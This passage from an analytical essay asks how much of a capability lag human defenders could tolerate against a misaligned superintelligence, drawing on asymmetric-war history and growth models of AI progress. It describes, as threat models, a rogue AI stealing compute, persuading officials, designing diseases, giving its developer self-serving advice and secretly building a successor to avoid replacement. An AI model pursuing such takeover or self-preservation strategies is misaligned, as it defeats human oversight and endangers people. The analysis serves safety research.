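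Vermeer considers specialized AI tools somewhat more promising, though speculative. One kind would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The tools would need strong hacking skills, and the need to keep them under human control could make them less effective. But defenders could run them in whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. If more computing power makes up for less skill, this advantage could offset some of the defenders' lag.

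*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. The impossible cases are a reason to invest now in limiting what an AI could attack.

### Which domain could bear the most lag

| Defense | Works without understanding the attack? | Time to deploy | How a smarter attacker could get around it |
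|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Yes, against airborne disease | Probably years | Use something that doesn't spread through the air |
| Nuclear deterrence | Yes, if people know who attacked | Already in place | Find the weapons or hide its own role |
| Robot forces | Only partly | Years | Use better tactics or take over the factories |
| Approval by several people | Yes | Weeks or months | Persuade all of them or avoid the rule |
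| AI advisers | No | Months for key officials | Make arguments the adviser can't refute |

Defenders could tolerate the most lag in biology, but only if people install the defenses in advance and the equipment works far better than it did in the Australian trial. The defender's AI could then be years behind and still protect people against airborne disease. Without that equipment, defenders would have to identify each disease and produce a treatment before it spread, and a lag of a few weeks could be fatal.

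Military force ranks second in how large a lag defenders can tolerate, as long as people control most of the factories and weapons. A large advantage in numbers can make up for worse AI, and nuclear deterrence has never required parity. If the attacker already runs the largest armies, military force ranks last, because even equal AI wouldn't save a country in France's position.

Defenders can probably tolerate the least lag in persuasion. Measured differences in persuasiveness between models are small, and approval rules can protect the most dangerous equipment, but an AI adviser has to recognize each new manipulation and convince a person in time. Failure would also spread to the other domains, because an attacker that persuaded the right officials could stop the installation of air filters or take command of an army without fighting it.

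## What wars between unequal sides show

Weak countries beat strong ones surprisingly often, which might suggest that a defender can win despite a large capability lag. The best-known evidence is political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), a study of 197 unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the strong side's figure, because strong powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the result was still at least five times the weak side's figure. In 1965, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. After halving the US figure, the ratio was about 50 to 1.

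Multiplying population by troop numbers makes the gap look larger than it is. A country with 3.2 times as many people and troops as its opponent counts as ten times as strong, which is just enough for the war to qualify.

The weak side won almost 30% of these wars. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* extends the article to 200 wars, of which the weak side won 28.5%, and shows that this share rose steadily over time. The table combines the book's results with the article's figures on strategy.

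| Period | Wars the weak side won | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 51% | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the weak side's victories to strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its army. An indirect strategy attacks its will to fight, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and wear the enemy down, or as a strong power does when it bombs or imprisons civilians. When both sides used the same type of strategy, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite types, the weak side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He argues that the delay defeats the strong side because its people expected a quick victory.

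### How well the numbers hold up

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so a draw such as the Korean War counts as a win for the weak side. This overstates how often the weak side won, but the method suits a defender that only has to avoid defeat.

The result about strategy depends on few cases. The two sides used opposite types of strategy in only 22 of the listed wars, and the weak side won 14 of them. It won another 35 in which both sides used the same type. The list also puts Vietnam among the wars with the same type of strategy, which contradicts a footnote, but moving it would barely change the percentages. When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft usually classified the whole war by its last phase. Counting each phase separately strengthens the effect, as the weak side won 78% of phases with opposite strategies and 23% of the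 others.

However, strategy explains little of the rise in the weak side's success rate over time. If opposite strategies raise that rate from 24% to 63%, the growth in their use from 6% to 22% of wars should have added about six percentage points, but the actual increase was 39 points.

In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) disputes explanations of colonial wars' outcomes based on armies' methods or on how deadly and motivated the rebels were. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research center, he found that governments were significantly more likely to lose colonial wars fought after 1918, and he argues that colonial rule had lost its legitimacy by then. If he is right, part of the weak side's success came from political norms that a misaligned AI would have no reason to respect.

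The data also give a rough estimate of m, the exponent in the ratio form. A side at least ten times as strong won about 2.5 times as often as it failed to win, so m is at most 0.4 by this measure of strength. For the wars since 1950, m is about zero, but the strong countries used only a small part of their strength, so this estimate doesn't show that a tenfold advantage made no difference.

### Why strong countries gave up

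Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that strong countries held back because the stakes were unequal. The weak side was fighting for survival, while the strong side was not at risk of losing its own territory and had other uses for its money and soldiers. At the height of the Vietnam War, American troops there made up less than a quarter of one percent of the US population. France had controlled Indochina for over 60 years with a local army of 15,000, but left in 1954 after losing a war in which it had deployed nearly 200,000. The Vietnamese could win without defeating France itself, as long as they made the war politically intolerable there.

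This mechanism would probably fail against a misaligned superintelligence that expected people to shut it down if it lost. Mack's own exceptions are cases where the stronger side cared more about the outcome. The Soviet Union considered Hungary and Czechoslovakia vital to its security and quickly crushed resistance there in 1956 and 1968. Mack also expected white settlers in Africa to be more formidable opponents than the distant governments that had supported them, because the settlers had nowhere else to go.

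An AI with no domestic public might still face political constraints. Portugal's dictatorship suppressed open opposition to its wars in Africa, but its ruling elite was still divided over them, and army officers overthrew the government in 1974. Several misaligned AIs fighting together could also disagree about whether a war was worth the losses. A single AI would have no such factions, but it might still stop if the fighting used resources it wanted for something else.

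Strong countries also *limit their own methods*. Mack observed that people object more to brutality when their own survival isn't at stake. The bombing of Dresden caused little outrage in Britain during the Second World War, but the use of napalm and herbicides in Vietnam caused widespread protest. Guerrillas rely on such limits because their families and farms remain within the enemy's reach. In the Caucasus, Russian troops made little progress against mountain fighters who attacked from the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

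An attacker that didn't need living people could destroy the guerrillas' hiding places and the population that fed them. It also wouldn't face the political backlash that France did in Algeria, where French forces used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957 but abandoned the country within about four years. This protection would therefore last only while the attacker still needed human workers to run its power plants and factories.

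*Outside support* is harder to judge. Mack notes that the Netherlands gave up Indonesia partly because the United States threatened to withdraw postwar aid. An AI would be vulnerable to similar pressure if it bought chips or electricity from companies in several countries, but not if it had its own factories. If it threatened everyone, no neutral power would be left to help the defenders. But outside support isn't always necessary. Arreguín-Toft found that weak sides without it were three times as likely to win when they used the opposite type of strategy from the stronger side as when they used the same type.

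Of the ways weaker sides win wars, refusing open battle is the most likely to still work against a misaligned superintelligence. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Guerrillas can hide in mountains, in cities or among sympathetic people, and an army that spreads out to find them becomes vulnerable everywhere. An AI with enough drones and sensors might find most hiding places, but it would also have to protect data centers, power lines and factories, which could spread its forces too thinly.

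However, surviving is only useful if delay favors the defender. Long wars tire human armies and wear out the public's patience, but an AI wouldn't tire, and if it kept building robots, each month of delay would make it stronger. Delay would help people mainly if their own AI was catching up or they were mobilizing resources faster than the attacker.

### Weaker in what?

Most of the weaker sides that won in these studies had fewer people, troops and weapons than their opponents but were just as intelligent. North Vietnamese commanders could understand American weapons, predict American politics and invent countermeasures. After losing several large battles, they learned to attack at such close range that American forces couldn't use artillery or aircraft without hitting their own troops.

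A lagging defender may be in the opposite position, with more people, factories and weapons but less intelligence. In that case, the 28.5% is a warning against relying on superior resources, because it is how often the materially stronger side failed to win. The defender could fail more often than that, because it would be slower than its opponent to understand what was going wrong. But people fighting for survival would commit far more of their resources than the United States did in Vietnam.

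Arreguín-Toft's measure of strength leaves out technology, so his list includes wars in which the side with more people and troops was less advanced. These wars come closest to a lagging defender's position. He codes the Second Opium War (1856–1860) and the war between China and Japan in 1894–1895 as failures for the strong side. The list doesn't name that side, but by population and troops it was almost certainly China. In the Opium War, British and French forces had much better weapons, the kind of lead that Kokotajlo estimated at 30 years. By 1894, China had modern battleships too, but Japan had better training and organization.

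In the Six-Day War of 1967, Egypt and its allies had far more people and troops than Israel, but Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning. Egypt and its allies lost before their larger populations could make a difference.

A larger but less skilled side can win if it has time. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, its first offensive failed badly. It reorganized, attacked again in February with a much larger force, and made Finland give up territory in March. About five Soviet soldiers died for every Finn. A defender AI with more resources than its attacker may similarly be able to recover from its mistakes, provided that the first attack doesn't destroy those resources or put them under the attacker's control.

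All of these wars were between people, so even the losers could understand what had beaten them. China could study European ships and buy its own. No war shows how a side fares against an opponent whose methods it can't understand.

### Cortés and Pizarro

In the Spanish conquests, small forces defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca. Accounts of these conquests usually mix together four causes, which the order of events helps to separate.

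*Technology* made the Spaniards far more dangerous in open combat, because they had steel swords and armor, horses, guns and large ships, but it wasn't enough by itself. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of Spaniards who had all of these advantages except the ships.

*Disease* came next, when smallpox reached the city later that year and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. The Spaniards were mostly immune, but their local allies were not, so the epidemic weakened both sides' armies. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's death led to a civil war between his sons.

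*Local allies* supplied most of Cortés's soldiers. When he returned in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of indigenous troops, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

*Experience* mattered most at Cajamarca. Pizarro knew that Cortés had gained control of an empire by seizing its ruler, but Atahualpa had never heard of that conquest. Atahualpa came to the meeting with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed, and the Spaniards attacked from hiding. Disease had helped divide the empire beforehand, but neither disease nor allies decided the fighting that day.

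A misaligned superintelligence could have all four advantages. It could invent better weapons, plan using the whole record of human history, design diseases that don't affect it and recruit people who hate their government. Recruitment may be the easiest for defenders to prevent, because people today can at least discuss the danger in advance. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help Cortés and couldn't know that Spain would end up ruling them too.

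The Incas also learned to fight Spanish cavalry. In a revolt that began in 1536, they ambushed it in narrow mountain passes, rolled boulders down on it and began to use captured horses. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572. But the Incas adopted these tactics almost four years after Cajamarca, when the Spaniards already held the capital. The Incas were also as intelligent as the invaders, and a less intelligent defender might need longer to learn.

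### Better technology makes mistakes more costly

The 1991 Gulf War suggests how a lag in skill and a lag in technology combine. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that the American-led coalition lost so few soldiers because of both its advanced weapons and Iraq's mistakes. Most explanations credited either the weapons or Iraq's poor morale, training and leadership, but in his view the weapons were so effective only against an opponent that made serious mistakes. For example, Iraqi units had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and often had no warning of an attack. Better sights and guns let American crews exploit such errors from a long distance.

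Suppose a defender's mistakes expose 40% of its tanks and the attacker's weapons destroy half of those, so the defender loses 20% of its tanks. If better weapons destroy 90% of the exposed tanks, the defender's losses rise to 36%. A skilled defender that exposes only 5% of its tanks would see its losses rise from 2.5% to 4.5%. The same improvement in weapons raises the unskilled defender's losses by 16 percentage points, eight times the increase for the skilled defender.

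A defender could therefore tolerate a larger gap in technology if it made fewer mistakes that better technology lets an opponent exploit. Armies can train in advance to avoid such mistakes, but they may neglect to. *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (The Diplomat, 2018) reports that Chinese military planners mainly learned from the war that the branches of the armed forces must fight together, and paid less attention to skill.

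Other armies already knew how to avoid the mistakes the Iraqi army made. An attacker far more intelligent than the defender could also exploit mistakes that nobody on the defender's side recognizes, and ordinary training wouldn't correct those.

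## Whether the gap widens or closes as both sides improve themselves

The defender's lag at the start of a conflict may change, because both sides can use their AI to develop better AI. Even if the defender stays one month behind, that month may come to matter less or far more, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

### One month behind on the same path

Suppose the attacker and the defender improve along the same path, and the defender reaches each point one month later. Let C be a system's capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

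$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C^p$$

If p is 1, capability grows by a constant percentage each month. If p is below 1, the percentage falls as the system improves, and if p is above 1, it rises.

If p = 0.5 and capability starts at zero, it reaches (t/2)² after t months. The attacker is four times as capable as the defender at month 2 but only about 1.2 times as capable at month 12, because the defender's one-month lag is by then a small fraction of the time both have spent improving. The ratio falls toward 1 for any p below 1.

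With p = 1, the ratio of the attacker's capability to the defender's never changes. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as the time horizons METR measured in 2026 did, an attacker with a one-month lead is always 1.2 times as capable as the defender.

With p = 2, growth speeds up so much that capability would become infinite on a particular date. If that date is month 12 for the attacker and month 13 for the defender, their capabilities are 1/(12 − t) and 1/(13 − t). The table shows the ratio between them in each case.

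| Month | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 11.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 11 |

The difference between the two sides' strengths can grow while the ratio shrinks. With p = 0.5, the difference rises from 0.75 at month 2 to 5.75 at month 12. The defender's chances therefore improve if winning depends on the ratio, but get worse if it depends on the difference.

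No real system becomes infinitely capable. Suppose progress in the p = 2 case stops at a capability of 10, which the attacker reaches at month 11.9 and the defender at month 12.9. With this cap, the attacker is more than twice as capable as the defender only between months 11 and 12.8. A defender that survives those 1.8 months soon catches up, so an explosive p is fatal mainly if the attacker can complete an attack within that period.

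### Which side of 1

Researchers haven't measured p directly, but they have estimated r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run. Efficiency is then Rʳ, where R is the total effort so far, and R grows in proportion to efficiency. Combining the two gives

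$$p = 2 - \frac{1}{r}$$

so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

Forethought, the research group where Tom Davidson works, estimated in 2025 that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a best guess of about 1.2. That puts p between −0.5 and 1.7, with a best guess also of about 1.2. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for different kinds of software were also mixed, with some above 1 and some below. If a shortage of computing power for experiments cuts the returns by two thirds, as in the estimate described earlier, an r of 1.2 becomes 0.4 and the ratio between the two sides shrinks. The evidence is therefore consistent with the lag becoming either harmless or fatal.

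### Thirty years become three

In 2019, Kokotajlo made the best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive, and it doesn't depend on explosive growth. Weapons aged quickly in the industrial era, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He argued that if AI progress is 10 to 100 times faster than industrial progress, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be as decisive as a 30-year lead was in that era. He thought a single AI project might well get that far ahead.

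Countries failed to keep such leads in the past because it is hard to keep technology secret across a whole economy. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, since it has far fewer people to watch and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also expected investors or a government to support the company even if it sold little. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world even if progress was gradual.

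In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated this with an industrial lead of 15 to 150 years, but his own factors give 5 to 50 years. The lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

### Ideas and months

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

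Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader is three years ahead because it has 300 that nobody else has. If progress becomes ten times faster, others can find 300 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader then needs 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

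This automatic shrinking happens only if the projects share progress. He compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach full speed. This is the p = 1 case of the growth model, in which the difference in capability grows while the ratio and the lag in months stay the same.

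He then supposed that the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which also helps the follower. For example, say the leader is 100 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 a month, so the lag is one month. Say also that by the time progress is ten times faster, the leader's own work has added 50 ideas to its lead. The follower is then 150 ideas behind but gains 1,000 a month, so the lag is only four or five days.

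Whether this protects a defender depends on how long an attack takes. If it takes weeks, a defender that catches up in five days will have every idea the attacker had at the start well before the attack ends. But if one of the 150 missing ideas allows a takeover within hours, the defender is worse off than it was with a one-month lag and 100 missing ideas.

Kokotajlo described his correction as close to the opposite of his original conclusion, at least if many projects contribute to progress. He still thought a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter suggested that secrets would be easier to keep than in earlier eras, because leaks and spying depend on people and so won't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic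 shrinking.

### Secrets, theft and imitation

AI companies already keep their research methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A project that doesn't sell its innovations gives up income it could spend on research. A government-funded project, or an AI with stolen money, could go without that income for longer.

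Theft can erase a lead quickly, depending on what the thief takes. A stolen copy of a misaligned AI is no use as a defender, but the defender might be able to use a stolen training method to train a model with different goals. That training would take time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says of copying in general that even if a follower understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving.

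Followers can also work out a discovery once they know it is possible. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less computing power. But leaders also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their models. A defender that published its work to win public trust would therefore make it easier for the attacker to copy.

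The most effective shortcut is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a better one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% on a test of graduate-level science, while models distilled from it scored 62% with 32 billion parameters and 34% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. The leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, as a hidden attacker presumably would. A defender that trained on a misaligned AI's outputs would also risk giving its own system the same goals.

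### Computing power and sabotage

Imitation matters so much to followers because most have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with less of it learns more slowly.

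Epoch AI also points out that the capability gap could widen as AI does more of the research, even if the gap in computing power stays the same, because companies with more chips can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own work. It treats this as a source of uncertainty, not a forecast. The same mechanism would favor a defender that controlled most of the world's data centers. If the defender improved 20% faster than the attacker, it would make up a six-month lag in 30 months. If it improved twice as fast, it would take six months.

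Sabotage changes the gap by slowing one side. In the p = 2 example, stopping the attacker's research for one month at month 11 lets the defender catch up. If the defender waits until month 11.9, the attacker is by then 11 times as capable. Sabotage therefore works best early, when the attacker's lead looks small and people have the least reason to take such a drastic step.

The attacker can also use sabotage, some of it legal. In his review, Kokotajlo noted that big companies with a technological lead often slow competitors down, for instance by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market. A misaligned AI that its developer trusted could recommend this as ordinary business strategy.

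### How large the alignment tax is

No one has measured the alignment tax for a superintelligence. Kokotajlo's estimates, more than three months in 2025 and probably more than a year in 2026, are judgments about work that nobody has done. He also treats the tax as a single delay. If a developer has to align each new generation of AI, the delay recurs, and the growth model gives a different result.

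Suppose alignment takes a fifth of the defender's research effort, so the defender improves only 80% as fast as an attacker of the same capability. With p = 0.5, the defender no longer approaches parity, and the attacker ends up about 1.6 times as capable. With p = 1 and a doubling time of 3.6 months for the attacker, an attacker that starts level with the defender is 1.6 times as capable after one year and 2.5 times as capable after two, and the ratio keeps growing. With p = 2, the attacker reaches its limit at month 12, and a defender that started level reaches it at month 15. A permanent slowdown can therefore be worse than a delay of several months, even if it sets the defender back less at first.

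The alignment tax may apply to the attacker too. A misaligned AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem its developers did, because the successor might not share its goals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland discusses whether AIs will be able to align their successors. If they can't, a careful attacker would have to stop improving itself, and a defender on the same path would catch up.

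Alignment's effect on the gap depends on the difference between how long each side takes to align its next system. If the defender needs 12 months and the attacker needs nine, alignment sets the defender back by only three. The attacker might need less time because it is better at research, doesn't have to satisfy regulators and may be able to improve itself in small steps instead of training a new system from scratch. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned system solves alignment and designs a successor that serves it. But an attacker still inside its developer's computers would have to do this work in secret.

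An attacker might also build a successor without first making sure that the successor shares its goals. If the attacker expects its developer to replace it soon, a successor with a 50% chance of sharing its goals could look better than one its developer chose. The argument about successors therefore applies less strongly to a desperate attacker than to one that can wait.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

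The best current evidence about self-improvement comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

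METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). This is weak evidence for a p above 1, because a growing budget for chips and staff can also make progress accelerate for a while.

Faster research can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which side speeds up. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after half a year the follower will be ten months behind at its own pace. If both double their pace, the follower will reach the leader's present level in two months instead of four.

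In November 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded from METR's figures that AI had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its forecasting model had given that a chance of under 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simple extensions of recent trends give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

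Mowshowitz agrees about the direction of the change but disagrees about its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift its arrival date substantially.

If such a researcher arrives, a lag of a few months could quickly become much more serious. Suppose it speeds up progress tenfold, and the follower gets its own version four months after the leader. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. But if the follower gets a copy on the first day, by theft or agreement, it can cover the original four-month gap in about 12 days. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. The leader's security at that moment could therefore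 affect the gap more than years of earlier competition.

### Measured lags between developers

Comparisons of real developers' models give some idea of how capability lags have behaved so far. Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It also compares Chinese models with American ones, which have led its capabilities index since 2023. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of these results, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

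| Models that trail | Period or date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, hacking | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
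| Chinese, general | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The general lag of open-weight models has grown slightly, from three months to four. On Epoch AI's index, it grew from about seven points to eight, but the plausible range for the eight-point figure is 7 to 11, so the change may be noise.

The four-month estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If catching up requires a higher score than the closed model's, the lag is six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. And the index leaves out models that the leading companies haven't released.

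By some measures, the gap between Chinese and American models is closing. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October the figure was about 3%, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

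The gap between two percentage scores can shrink without the follower catching up. Suppose the leader's odds of solving a task are always three times the follower's. The leader might score 75% and the follower 50% on a hard test, then 97% and 91.5% on an easier one, or on the same kind of test after both have improved. The gap falls from 25 points to 5.5, although the relative odds haven't changed.

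Harder tests still show large differences. In July 2026, American and British government researchers tested the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). That is a gap of about 330 points on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. The chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

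Measured in months, the lags have stayed roughly the same or grown a little, but the gap in time horizons has widened because progress is now faster. At the older doubling time of seven months, a three-month lag meant the follower's time horizon was 1.3 times shorter, while at the 2026 pace, a four-month lag means it is 2.2 times shorter.

These followers weren't defending anyone against the leader, and a real defender might fall further behind than they did. They could study the leader's products and train on its outputs, which a hidden attacker wouldn't allow. But they had much less computing power than the companies they were trying to catch up with, whereas an aligned defender with government support might have more than its opponent.

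The lag also varies around its average. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By its account, this has happened with early scaling, with reasoning and now with agents. An attacker that could choose when to strike would do so just after a breakthrough. For a defender in the position of the Chinese developers, the lag could then be closer to the 14-month maximum than to the seven-month average.
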